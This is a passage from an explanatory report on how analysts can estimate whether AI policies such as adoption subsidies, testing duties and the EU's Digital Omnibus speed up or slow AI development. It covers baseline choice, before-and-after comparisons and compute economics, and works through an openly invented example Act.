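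This is a good defence of the coders, but it does not justify a minister or campaigner citing a count of restrictive laws as proof that a country is slowing AI down. Coding the invented Act would correctly identify the refund and the testing duty as the provisions to investigate, but it could not show how much either speeds up or slows development.

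## Choosing what the policy is compared with

To judge how much the refund or the testing duty speeds up or slows down AI development, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without it. Every claim about a policy's effect relies on such a counterfactual, even if it is unstated. For example, someone who says that a law slowed AI development is claiming that models would have improved faster without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the analyst has to choose a baseline, and two careful people who choose different baselines can reach opposite conclusions about the same law.

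### What official guidance asks for

US government agencies have had to estimate the costs and benefits of their major rules for decades, and the Environmental Protection Agency has written guidance for the economists who do it. In 2010, the EPA defined a baseline as "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation". In the current edition, it describes the baseline as how the world would evolve without the regulation. It stresses that comparing the world with and without a policy is quite different from comparing the world before and after it, because the economy and technology would have changed anyway.

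The baseline should also include other rules that the government has already made final, and rules that are certain to come, such as those a court has ordered. If an existing programme is about to expire, the baseline should let it expire. Assumptions about technology, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, should be the same with and without the policy unless there is a reason to think the policy would change them.

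The EPA normally recommends a single baseline, because readers given several can easily compare the costs from one with the benefits from another. Dale Whittington, an economist who has commented on the US government's guidance, worries more about bias. An analyst can choose a baseline that makes a rule's benefits look large or small, depending on whether they support or oppose the rule. Whittington would therefore make it standard practice to use several baselines, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice.

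Whittington's advice seems better for AI policy. The EPA itself allows several baselines when no single description of the world without the rule is reasonable, and that will often be the case for AI, because people disagree about how fast it is progressing. Two or three baselines are usually enough.

### Four baselines

Suppose developers currently test each frontier model for 20 days before release, and have been adding about 10 days a year. An existing law will require 45 days from next year. The legislature then passes the fictional AI Growth and Testing Act, which requires 60 days. If the Act had failed, a stricter bill requiring 120 days would probably have passed. The table shows how much testing the Act adds two years from now, compared with each of four baselines.

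| Baseline | Days of testing without the Act | Days the Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions frozen as they are | 20 | 40 |
| Existing trends continued | 40 | 20 |
| Laws already scheduled | 45 | 15 |
| The policy most likely to have passed instead | 120 | −60 |

The Act's text is the same in every row. It adds 40 days of testing or removes 60, depending on the comparison. (These are days before release, which need not delay development.)

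**Frozen conditions** are easy to measure, which is probably why people use them so often. *Baselines*, a briefing from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, gives the example of a coal dust rule that the US Department of Labor proposed in 2010. The department assumed, without giving evidence, that mines would keep receiving as many citations as in the previous year. The error might be small in a slow-moving industry, but a frozen baseline is almost always wrong in AI, where the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every few months.

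**Existing trends** are a better comparison, but the analyst has to decide which trend to extend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which gets steeper over time, and tested how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. A straight line through the older data would have been too low for those three, and an analyst who used it would have credited the gap to any law passed around the time of the acceleration.

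**Scheduled laws** have the advantage that anyone can look them up. The EPA's definition combines them with existing trends, which is a sensible default for judging a law on its own. This baseline can still mislead if officials would not have enforced the scheduled law or the legislature would have repealed it.

**The most likely alternative** is the most relevant baseline for a legislator choosing between two bills. It is also the hardest to establish, because it requires predicting politics as well as technology.

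### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The sign changes in the same way for a real law, the EU's AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas such as education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and systems that are part of products EU safety law already covers. The EU postponed these duties before any of them had started to apply.

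The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for rules on AI systems in sensitive areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities to supervise companies, so keeping the old dates could have made compliance much more expensive.

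The Omnibus loosens the law compared with the old timetable, because it gives companies another 16 months in the first case and 12 in the second. The amended law is still a restriction compared with having no AI Act, since the duties remain and will apply from the new dates. The comparison with the old timetable shows the effect of the amendment, which is what a member of the European Parliament who voted for the Omnibus is responsible for. A company deciding whether to sell in Europe or elsewhere cares more about the effect of the whole amended Act, which is found by comparing it with having no Act.

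A frozen baseline gives a third, misleading result. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of duties would have begun. Someone who compared the rules that applied in 2029 with those that applied on 26 July 2026 would find many new duties and might conclude that the Omnibus had tightened the law, when it had postponed those duties.

The likely alternatives differed less from the final law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, with a delay of at most 16 months. The final law delays the duties for systems in sensitive areas by exactly 16 months, so the Commission's version would have started them on the same day or earlier. Compared with that proposal, the Omnibus is at least as loose. But Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) records that the Parliament and the Council,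 which represents the member states' governments, had both rejected the flexible date by March 2026. The Parliament's position that month already had the two dates that became law, so compared with that position, the final text did not change when the high-risk duties begin.

The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Compared with the old timetable, the Omnibus is therefore stricter on these systems and looser on high-risk ones. The bans apply to the sale and use of such systems, and under the official text, they should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical abilities.

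Even if the Omnibus is compared with the old timetable, it is hard to tell how much it loosened the law. If the standards had still been late in August 2026, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply, and the postponement saved them a lot of trouble. If the supervising authorities had been late as well, many companies might have ignored the duties for a while, and the postponement saved them less. Some companies will already have spent money preparing. The EPA's 2010 guidance accounts for such early preparation by letting analysts start the comparison before a rule takes effect, when people begin to act on it.

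All of this concerns which duties would have applied. Whether such duties slow AI development, and by how much, is a separate question that requires evidence about what developers did.

### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

The simplest way to judge a policy is to compare the pace of AI development before and after it. This comparison assumes the pace would have stayed the same without the policy, so it attributes the effects of everything else that changed to the policy.

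OpenAI's pretraining loss shows how large the error can be. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham in November 2026, found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early in the year. They used OpenAI's figures for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from the company's own code. Suppose the invented Act had taken effect on 1 February 2026, around when the decline sped up. A before-and-after comparison would attribute to the Act the whole increase in the rate of decline, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year, or 86% of the new rate, even if the Act had no effect on OpenAI.

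OpenAI had its own reasons to speed up. gw attributes the break to a two-year backlog of pre-training improvements and notes that it coincides with a model known as Spud, from around March 2026. gw also thinks OpenAI had spare compute by then. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. If so, OpenAI had probably begun training Spud before February, and a law that took effect that month could hardly have caused the break.

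The "before" period was also unusual. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little in pretraining loss. OpenAI's progress then came mostly from later stages of training. After so little change in pretraining loss, even a return to an ordinary pace would look like an acceleration. The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of unseen text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

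A before-and-after comparison can also get the direction of a policy's effect wrong. Suppose the loss would have fallen by 0.2 a year from February 2026 without the Act. The Act would then have cut the pace by 22%, to 0.156 a year, but progress would still look seven times faster than before.

The EPA suggests comparing regulated firms with similar ones that a rule does not cover. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between their changes is the effect of the rule. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If a law covered OpenAI but not Anthropic, an analyst could use the loss curve that Kaplan published for Anthropic on 4 December 2026 as the comparison. If the law covered both companies, the analyst could not isolate its effect this way, but the curve could still help, because a law that took effect for both in February would be unlikely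 to cause a sudden change at only one of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been on parallel paths, since progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and in Anthropic's only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale training of reasoning models may have caused both accelerations, with Anthropic adopting it later. If a 2024 law had applied only to OpenAI, difference-in-differences would have made the law look like a powerful accelerator, because OpenAI adopted the method that year and Anthropic had not yet done so. The analyst needs to know why the two groups might have diverged without the law. A long record of them moving together beforehand is the best evidence that they would have kept doing so.

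### Policies that change little because something would have happened anyway

Comparison with a baseline can show that a policy that looks impressive on paper has almost no effect, for example because it requires what firms already do. If every frontier developer already tests its models for at least 60 days, the invented Act's testing requirement adds no testing and causes no delay beyond some paperwork.

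In 2012, the EPA analyzed its own rule limiting greenhouse gas emissions from new coal-fired power plants. It expected that no one would build such plants in the period it was studying, so it concluded that the rule would have neither costs nor benefits. The Mercatus Center praised the analysis and asked why, in that case, the agency needed the rule.

A duty to test for 60 days before release has no effect on developers who already test for that long. But they might cut testing to 20 days when a rival is about to overtake them, and the duty would then delay release by 40 days. The policy should therefore be judged to have no effect now, with a possible delay to release later if firms would otherwise have tested less.

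To estimate what firms would have done without the law, an analyst needs records of how long they tested before anyone proposed it, since some may have started testing because they expected the law. In that case, the law caused the testing even though the testing began first. It also helps to know what developers the law doesn't cover do, and whether testing times were already rising or falling.

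**A government may subsidise a data centre that the company would have built anyway.** The part of a supported activity that would not have happened without the support is called its additionality. Suppose a government gives $100 million each to ten data centres, seven of which would have gone ahead without it. The government will announce ten data centres, but the subsidy produced only three, at a cost of about $333 million each. A forecast that counts the compute in all ten will exaggerate the subsidy's effect by a factor of more than three.

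For the other seven, the subsidy at first appears not to accelerate AI development at all. It still could if the company spent the money it saved on more chips, or if the subsidy led it to finish in 2028 instead of 2029, which counts as an extra year of use. The subsidy might also move a data centre from a neighbouring country, which would add to national compute without changing the world's total.

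If a company had bought the land, signed a power contract and ordered the chips before it applied for funding, it would probably have built the data centre without the money. An official can also look at applicants who narrowly missed the funding threshold. If most of them built their data centres anyway, most of the winners probably would have too. An applicant's statement that it needed the money is weak evidence, because it would say so either way.

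### Binding constraints and redundant obstacles

**A permit reform when chips are the binding constraint** changes little at first, even if every project it approves is new. A chip cannot run without a powered building, and a powered building is no use without chips, so

$$\text{usable compute} = \min(\text{chips},\ \text{chips that the buildings can power})$$

Suppose a country's developers have 100,000 advanced chips and buildings that can power 120,000. Faster permits raise that capacity to 180,000. Developers still have only 100,000 chips to use, so the reform has not sped up AI development.

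A year later, 50,000 more chips arrive. The reform lets the buildings power all 150,000 chips, when otherwise they could power only 120,000. It therefore has no effect in its first year but raises usable compute by 25% in its second, provided that developers could not have rented space elsewhere. To tell which constraint is binding, an analyst can look for chips waiting in warehouses, which indicate that power is scarce, or finished data centres with empty racks, which indicate that chips are scarce. Waiting times and resale prices for chips also help. The forecast for the second year also depends on chip deliveries, so the analyst needs the manufacturers' order books as well as the permit records.

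Other inputs can partly make up for one another. In a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt,

$$\text{pace} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the compute for experiments. Here neither input is ever completely useless. Doubling the labour alone makes software progress 46% faster, and doubling the compute alone makes it 37% faster. If the 25% of extra compute in the example all went to experiments in the same proportion as before, research would speed up by about 11%. An analyst who assumes a strict limit when the inputs can partly replace each other will dismiss policies that do have some effect.

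**Either of two obstacles may be enough to block progress.** A company wants to open a data centre in 2028, but a local building ban runs until 2030, and the electricity company doesn't plan to build the necessary power line before then. The table gives the opening date in each case.

| | The ban stays | The government lifts the ban |
|---|---|---|
| **The power line comes in 2030** | 2030 | 2030 |
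| **The power line comes in 2028** | 2030 | 2028 |

Neither lifting the ban nor adding the line speeds up the data centre on its own, but together they bring it forward by two years. A simple before-and-after comparison gives all the credit to whichever reform comes second.

The same puzzle arises with restrictions. Suppose one law requires six months of testing before release and another requires a six-month licence review, and the two can run at the same time. A defender of either law can argue that it adds no delay, because the other would hold up the model anyway. Both defenders are right, since repealing only one law would not bring the release forward, but together the laws delay it by six months.

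The solution is to calculate the effect of each law separately and of both together, as the EPA recommends for rules with several distinct provisions. Here, each law adds no delay if the other is already in force, and the two together add six months. Some analysts would average each law's added delay over the two possible orders of adopting them, which assigns three months to each. That is a fair way to divide responsibility, but repealing only one law would save no time.

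The baseline can settle the matter when one change is already certain. If the electricity company has signed a contract to build the line by 2028, the line belongs in the baseline, and lifting the ban saves the full two years. Otherwise, the best evidence comes from places with only one of the obstacles. If data centres in towns with a ban but plenty of power also wait until the ban ends, the ban alone is enough to cause the delay.

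### A weak law that forestalls a strict one

A restriction can speed up development by preventing a stricter one. Suppose a weak law delays frontier capabilities by one month, and its passage stops a strict bill that would have delayed them by seven. The weak law slows development by one month compared with no law, but speeds it up by six months compared with the strict bill.

Usually nobody knows whether the strict bill would have passed. If its chance was $p$ without the weak law, and the weak law reduced that chance to zero, then the expected delay from the weak law is

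$$1 - 7p$$

in months. At a 10% chance, the weak law causes an expected delay of about nine days. At 50%, it brings capabilities forward by two and a half months. The two effects cancel out at one in seven, or about 14%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the weak law prevents the strict one. If the weak law only reduces the chance of a strict law from 50% to 40%, and the strict law would replace the weak one, the expected gain shrinks to about three days. A weak law could even make a strict one more likely by creating an agency whose staff want to do more. If the chance rose from 50% to 60%, the weak law would cause an expected delay of 1.1 months.

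The verdict therefore depends on whether the strict bill would have passed without the weak law. An analyst can check whether the strict bill had enough votes, whether its sponsors dropped it when the weak law passed, and whether similar states without a weak law went on to pass strict ones. Public statements about the strict bill's chances deserve some suspicion, because both its sponsor and a lobbyist who has to explain to clients why he supported the weak law have a reason to exaggerate them.

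In 2019, the EPA repealed a 2015 rule about which waters federal law protects. The effect of the repeal depended heavily on how many states would keep protecting their waters to the 2015 standard. Because the agency didn't know how many would, it gave results for several baselines. The same approach would suit a federal law that overrides state AI laws, since its effect depends on which laws the states would otherwise have passed.

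### Whether counterfactuals are too speculative to use

A sceptic could object that choosing a comparison is guesswork, because anyone can imagine a stricter bill or a faster trend, and a dishonest analyst can use one to justify any verdict. It might be safer to stick to what the law says and what happened afterwards.

Treating what happened after a policy as the policy's effect assumes that nothing else would have changed. This assumption is also a counterfactual, and the OpenAI figures show how wrong it can be. A person who refuses to choose a baseline still uses one, usually the frozen baseline, without having to defend it.

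The sceptic has a stronger case about the numbers. The Mercatus Center harshly criticises the EPA's own 1997 study of the US Clean Air Act, which estimated that without the law, six American cities would have had dirtier air than Bombay. With that baseline, the agency put the law's benefits at between $6 trillion and $50 trillion. The Mercatus Center thinks the true figure must be much lower, because other things would have made the air cleaner even without the law. It also graded the baselines in 72 US rules from 2008 to 2010. The average was 2.4 out of 5, and 19 rules scored zero or one, meaning the baseline was missing, unclear or had no evidence behind it.

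Even with good access to data at Anthropic, METR produced a very wide estimate of the speed-up there. Tadepalli says METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to the research, but argues that the share is below half. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments, and some of the progress comes from that compute. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute look more effective.

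Analysts who are unsure which baseline is right can report that uncertainty and test several baselines. The US Department of Transportation did this in 2011 for a proposed rule requiring electronic recorders in some commercial vehicles. It compared three versions of the rule against three baselines, two of which depended on another rule it had not finished. One version had the highest net benefits against all three, so the department could choose it without knowing which baseline was right. Similarly, an AI policy that slows development relative to every plausible baseline is a decelerator, even if the exact size of the effect is unknown.

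When a policy accelerates development against one baseline and slows it against another, the analyst can attach a condition to the verdict, such as "The law slows development unless the strict bill had at least a one-in-seven chance of passing." People can then look for evidence about the bill's chances. The EPA also allows analysts to give each baseline a probability and report how likely each result is. But without evidence for the probabilities, this only makes a guess look precise. If plausible baselines give opposite results and there is no reason to prefer one, the verdict should be "unknown".

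## Whether promoting adoption speeds up development

The investor's case for the invented Act's refund depends on more use leading to more revenue, then to more investment, then to more compute and researchers, and finally to better models. AI as a whole has followed roughly this path since 2022. ChatGPT, released that year, attracted hundreds of millions of users, and an investment boom followed. But a subsidy speeds up development only if it increases use and that increase leads to every later step.

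### From more use to more revenue

Many of the businesses that claim the refund would have bought AI anyway, so it may add little new spending. The refund is a fifth of what a business spends, so if the government pays out $1 billion a year, those businesses are spending $5 billion. If they would have spent $4 billion without the Act, sellers gain only $1 billion in new revenue.

Sellers may also change their prices in response to a subsidy. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse a developer whose customer adapts the developer's model into a product. The customer gets better at working with the model through use, so the developer may charge little at first to keep the customer later. A subsidy can make this strategy less attractive. The developer then raises its fee by more than the subsidy, so the customer pays more than before and does less to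 adapt the model. Under other conditions, a small subsidy benefits everyone, including a rival developer. The analysis is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which outcome is more common. Even when the customer pays more and adapts the model less, the developer could gain from the subsidy, which would then hinder adoption while helping to pay for development.

Some of the new revenue never reaches a company that builds frontier models. When a bakery buys a scheduling tool, the toolmaker passes on only part of the money to the developer of the underlying model. If the tool runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the developer may get nothing.

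The developer may also be abroad. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) puts venture capital investment in AI at $258.7 billion that year. About 75% went to firms in the United States, 6% to firms in the European Union, and 5% each to firms in China and the United Kingdom. These figures measure investment rather than sales, but a European government that subsidises AI use would probably send much of the money to American developers. That might speed up frontier development worldwide while doing little for Europe's own models.

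### From revenue to compute

Extra revenue matters most if developers are short of money, and lately the leading ones have not been. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors committed nearly $50 billion in loans for the project, many of them before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026. Two suppliers, Google and the chip company Broadcom, helped by promising to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. The largest group of loans with Broadcom's backing carried 5.75% interest, and a smaller group without it carried 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be what limits frontier compute in the near term.

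Those investors were betting on future revenue, so adoption still matters because it affects what they expect. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI argued that investors prefer to expand in steps, looking at the returns from each step before paying for the next. Investors may also have become more important. By June 2026, five of the largest technology companies were on course to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If customers lost interest, investment could fall quickly.

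Some signs of this appeared in June. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies balking at the cost of AI and cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive". A long-term adoption programme could support investment in a downturn by keeping some of these customers buying AI. A one-year refund would give investors little evidence of demand after it ends.

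Developers then have to find compute to buy. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. When the market is this tight, part of any extra revenue goes into pushing prices up further. Frontier developers can still expand by outbidding others, since the five with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

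AI developers sometimes outbid each other for computing capacity. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity, according to a company filing quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The capacity is in data centres built for xAI, a competing frontier developer that SpaceX now owns. The deal gave Anthropic more compute quickly, but the chips already existed and xAI could have used them for its own research.

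### What drug markets show about demand

Larger markets tend to have more innovation, but this correlation is weak evidence that larger markets cause innovation, because better products also create larger markets. The same problem arises in AI, where better models attract more users. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by studying the ageing of the American population. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs used mainly by young people shrank and the market for drugs used in middle age grew, regardless of progress in drug research. They calculated how much ageing alone would change the market for each category of drug, and compared this with the number of new drugs that US regulators approved in that category.

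A 1% increase in a drug category's potential market, measured only by the number of people in each age group and their incomes, led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. In another data set, a 1% increase in the potential market went with an increase of about 4% in actual sales, so innovation rose roughly in proportion to sales.

A later study, *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much weaker response. It predicted the size of each market from the number of deaths its diseases caused worldwide and from countries' GDP. A 10% larger market brought 2.5% more new drugs.

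Government policy can create this kind of demand. Acemoglu and Linn describe research by the economist Amy Finkelstein on policies that made vaccines more profitable, such as the 1993 decision that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, would cover flu vaccinations. Companies responded by starting more clinical trials of new vaccines for the same diseases.

The drug evidence supports the investor's general idea, but it applies imperfectly to AI. Acemoglu and Linn compared categories of drugs, so some of the increase may have come from companies moving research from one disease to another. Similarly, more demand from small businesses might lead developers to improve their bookkeeping tools instead of the general abilities of their best model.

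Drug companies also seemed to respond to changes in the population 10 to 20 years ahead. AI developers work much faster, but they too invest for markets they expect to last. This is another reason to expect a temporary refund to speed up development less than a permanent one that costs the same each year.

### What happens when the government is the customer

Governments can promote adoption by buying AI themselves, and direct evidence on this comes from China. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied 7,837 firms that made facial recognition software, about 1,100 of which won government contracts between 2013 and 2019. A firm that works for the police gets money and useful connections, as well as footage from street cameras that it can use to train software for shops and other private customers.

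To isolate the effect of the data, the three economists counted the software products each firm had registered before and after its first contract with a public security agency. They then compared the change between firms whose contract came from an area with many surveillance cameras per person and firms whose contract came from an area with few. This method, called triple differences, is a more elaborate version of difference-in-differences. It removes from the estimate any benefit that both kinds of contract provide.

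Three years later, firms with data-rich contracts had gained about 1.9 more commercial products than the other firms, an increase of 20% over their level before the contract. They had also gained 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 52%. The benefit of the data outweighed any loss from engineers moving from commercial products to government work. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, as this method requires.

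Both groups released more commercial software after winning a contract, but firms that win contracts may have been growing anyway, so the comparison between the two groups is more reliable. It suggests that government contracts speed up product development when they provide something firms can't easily get elsewhere. A refund on AI subscriptions doesn't do that. The study also counted software products, and a firm can release many of those without advancing the frontier. Data-rich contracts did lead to more video recognition software, though, which is technically demanding.

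Other government contracts may discourage ambitious research. *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth* (Arrieta Vidal and Zavala, 2026) uses German data to argue that contracts often reward firms for delivering exactly what was specified. Firms then have less reason to attempt products that are new to the market, so they put more effort into incremental ones. A government contract for a chatbot that answers tax questions could have the same effect on its AI supplier.

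*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, a broader study by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, covers national AI policies in 42 countries. It uses difference-in-differences to compare AI inventors in countries that had adopted such a policy with inventors in countries that had not. After a policy began, inventors filed more patents that were unlike existing ones. But their total filings fell relative to the comparison group's, and other inventors cited their patents less often. Output started to recover after three years.

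Many of these policies funded research, scholarships and computing infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence about adoption in particular. Patents are also a poor measure of progress at the frontier. Still, the results show that an evaluation in a policy's first two years could find a slowdown even if the policy has benefits that take longer to appear.

### Serving customers or doing research

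More adoption can also slow development, because customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Ten times as much AI use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, as an interviewee explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, whereas an extra user costs almost nothing in most software businesses.

Because of this competition for compute, some people see adoption as a way to slow risky research. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published a response to the AI company employees who had asked for tools to pace automated AI development. The response recommends identifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to safety work or to "diffusion",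 which means running existing models for customers and building new applications.

IFP does not argue that the evidence yet justifies this. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to draw up guidelines first, including a plan for moving researchers and compute without ruining the companies. IFP also expects that, even with such limits, AI could improve much faster than it does today.

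The refund and IFP's proposal both move compute from research to customers, yet the investor expects the refund to speed up development. It could do so because developers are free to spend the profits on more research. IFP's proposal would need some way to stop the extra revenue from later funding the same risky research on a larger scale.

Anthropic's finances help to show when the extra revenue outweighs the lost compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 the company spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for customers, a split of about 60 to 40. Revenue was $4.5 billion, so serving customers used 60 cents of each dollar of revenue and left 40 cents.

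Suppose a developer with this split has 100 units of compute, and a very large adoption programme increases use by 5%. Serving customers now takes 42 units instead of 40. Until new chips arrive, the extra two units have to come from research. The extra revenue is enough to pay for 3.3 new units, so when they arrive, the developer can return two units to research and add another 1.3. The table uses the assumption from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute.

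| | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 40 | 60 | 100% |
| While waiting for chips | 42 | 58 | 98.3% |
| After the chips arrive | 42 | 61.3 | 101.1% |

Each year of waiting sets the developer back about six days of progress, and each year after the wait gains back about four, so it needs about one and a half times as long as the wait to catch up. It could catch up sooner if it saved the revenue it earned while waiting and spent that on compute too. If it paid the profits to shareholders instead, it would never catch up.

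The length of the wait depends on what is scarce. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five years. In the example, development would be ahead after 15 months if the developer only had to buy chips, but only after ten years if it had to wait four years for a new factory.

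Developers can limit how much customers use, as many already do on monthly subscriptions, instead of taking the compute from research. The refund would then help small businesses but leave less compute for other customers, with little immediate effect on research. This may be realistic, because Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that compute supply fell short of demand despite record investment.

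More efficient software also relieves the shortage. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the compute behind it grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 77% more work for customers. At that rate, about a month of improvement would absorb the 5% increase in use. But other customers want that capacity too, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

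Promoting adoption is most likely to slow development when compute is scarce and developers use it to serve customers first. It is more likely to speed up development over several years, if chip supply can expand and developers reinvest their profits.

### How much an adoption programme could change

Either effect will usually be small, because public programmes are tiny compared with private spending on AI. Shenzhen, one of China's main technology centres, subsidises up to half of firms' compute costs from an annual budget of 500 million yuan (about $70 million). Beijing has a similar scheme worth 100 million yuan. Both figures come from *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). Anthropic spends the equivalent of Shenzhen's annual subsidy budget in less than two days at the full rate of its contract with SpaceX.

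National governments can spend more, though not always on the kind of adoption the Act promotes. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) finds that US federal AI contracts are growing sharply but remain concentrated in the Defense Department. The table compares the Act's $1 billion a year with the Shenzhen scheme and private spending in 2026, using figures from Epoch AI and Axios.

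| Spending | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| Shenzhen's compute subsidies | $0.07 billion |
| Refunds under the invented Act | $1 billion |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, at its third-quarter rate | $40 billion |
| OpenAI's compute | $50 billion |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | $700 billion |

In the earlier example, the refunds led businesses to spend an extra $1 billion, but only part of that would fund frontier research. If half goes to OpenAI and Anthropic and the rest to toolmakers and other developers, the two companies gain $500 million in revenue. If serving the new customers costs them $300 million, they have $200 million left for research.

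The two companies together spend about $90 billion a year on compute. If 60% of that goes to research, as it did at Anthropic in 2025, the extra $200 million increases their research compute by about 0.4%. Under the square-root assumption, the pace of development rises by about 0.2%, and a capability that was a year away arrives about 16 hours sooner.

The drug studies give estimates of a similar size. The two companies' combined annualized revenue was about $72 billion in early 2026, so an extra $500 million would make their market about 0.7% larger. A capability a year away would arrive about 15 hours sooner if innovation responded as weakly as in the later drug study, or two and a half days sooner if innovation rose in proportion to sales.

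Even if the Act had caused all $5 billion of the subsidised purchases and all the money had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, the gain would still be less than a week. To bring a capability forward from twelve months away to eleven, the two companies would need about 19% more research compute, or $10 billion worth a year. At a 40% margin, they would need about $26 billion in new revenue to pay for it. If half of each refunded dollar reached them as new revenue, as in the example, the government would have to pay out about $50 billion a year.

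The same subsidy could matter more in a country whose developers earn less. China's six leading AI firms together have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so $500 million in new sales would increase their revenue by a much larger percentage. The effect on Chinese development would depend on whether those firms could buy more chips with the money. If they couldn't, the new customers would compete with the firms' researchers for existing chips.

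## Whether regulating developers slows development

The lawyer expected the invented Act's testing requirement to slow AI development by taking up engineers' time and delaying revenue. Rules can slow developers down in several other ways, but some can save them time.

### How rules can slow development

Complying with a rule takes money and staff time that a company could otherwise spend on research. Much of this burden is the same for every company, so it is hardest on small ones. A report that takes 500 hours to write would occupy one of a startup's five engineers for three months, but it would take up a tiny share of staff time at a company with thousands of employees. The loss to research also depends on who does the work. A company can hire lawyers to describe its procedures without interrupting its researchers, but testing a new model for dangerous abilities may require the same people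 who are building the next one.

Approval takes time as well as money. If a developer needs a licence to train a model, its research has to wait. If it needs approval only to release the model, its researchers can keep working, but the company loses some sales and learns later how customers use the product.

Companies can also withhold products from places with strict rules. In 2024, Meta announced that it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, in the EU. Apple held back AI features there too. People elsewhere could still use the models. Withholding a product slows adoption in one region, but it slows development only if the lost sales reduce the research budget. While chips are scarce, doing so could free some for research.

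Uncertainty about a rule can delay investment even if the rule turns out to be mild. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a product that will bring in $130 million under a mild rule or $90 million under a strict one, and the two are equally likely. If it invests now, its expected profit is $10 million. If it waits a year for the government to decide and invests only if the rule is mild, its expected profit is $15 million, so it delays a project it would otherwise start now.

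Frontier developers have less reason to wait than the company in the example. That company would go ahead immediately if a year's delay cost it more than a third of its profit, and a frontier developer that waited a year would probably lose much more than that to its rivals.

### How rules can speed it up

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. Companies can plan when they know what the law requires, whereas unclear liability may stop them from acting at all. Rules can also increase sales. A hospital that cannot judge an AI system itself may be willing to buy one that has passed a recognised test. A shared standard also saves developers work, since they can run one set of tests instead of a different set for every customer or country.

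Some evidence that clear rules help comes from cryptocurrency. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) compared European crypto startups covered by a new EU regulation with firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. The regulation raised quarterly venture funding by 7 to 9%. The gain was in late-stage investment, which rose by 14 to 17%, while funding for young companies did not change significantly. But American regulators sued several large crypto exchanges in 2023, which may have depressed funding in California and made the European rules look more helpful than they were.

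The most ambitious claim is the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, that well-designed regulation prompts innovation that offsets some or all of the cost of complying. In the weak version, regulated firms innovate more, and in the strong version they also become more competitive than they would have been without the rules.

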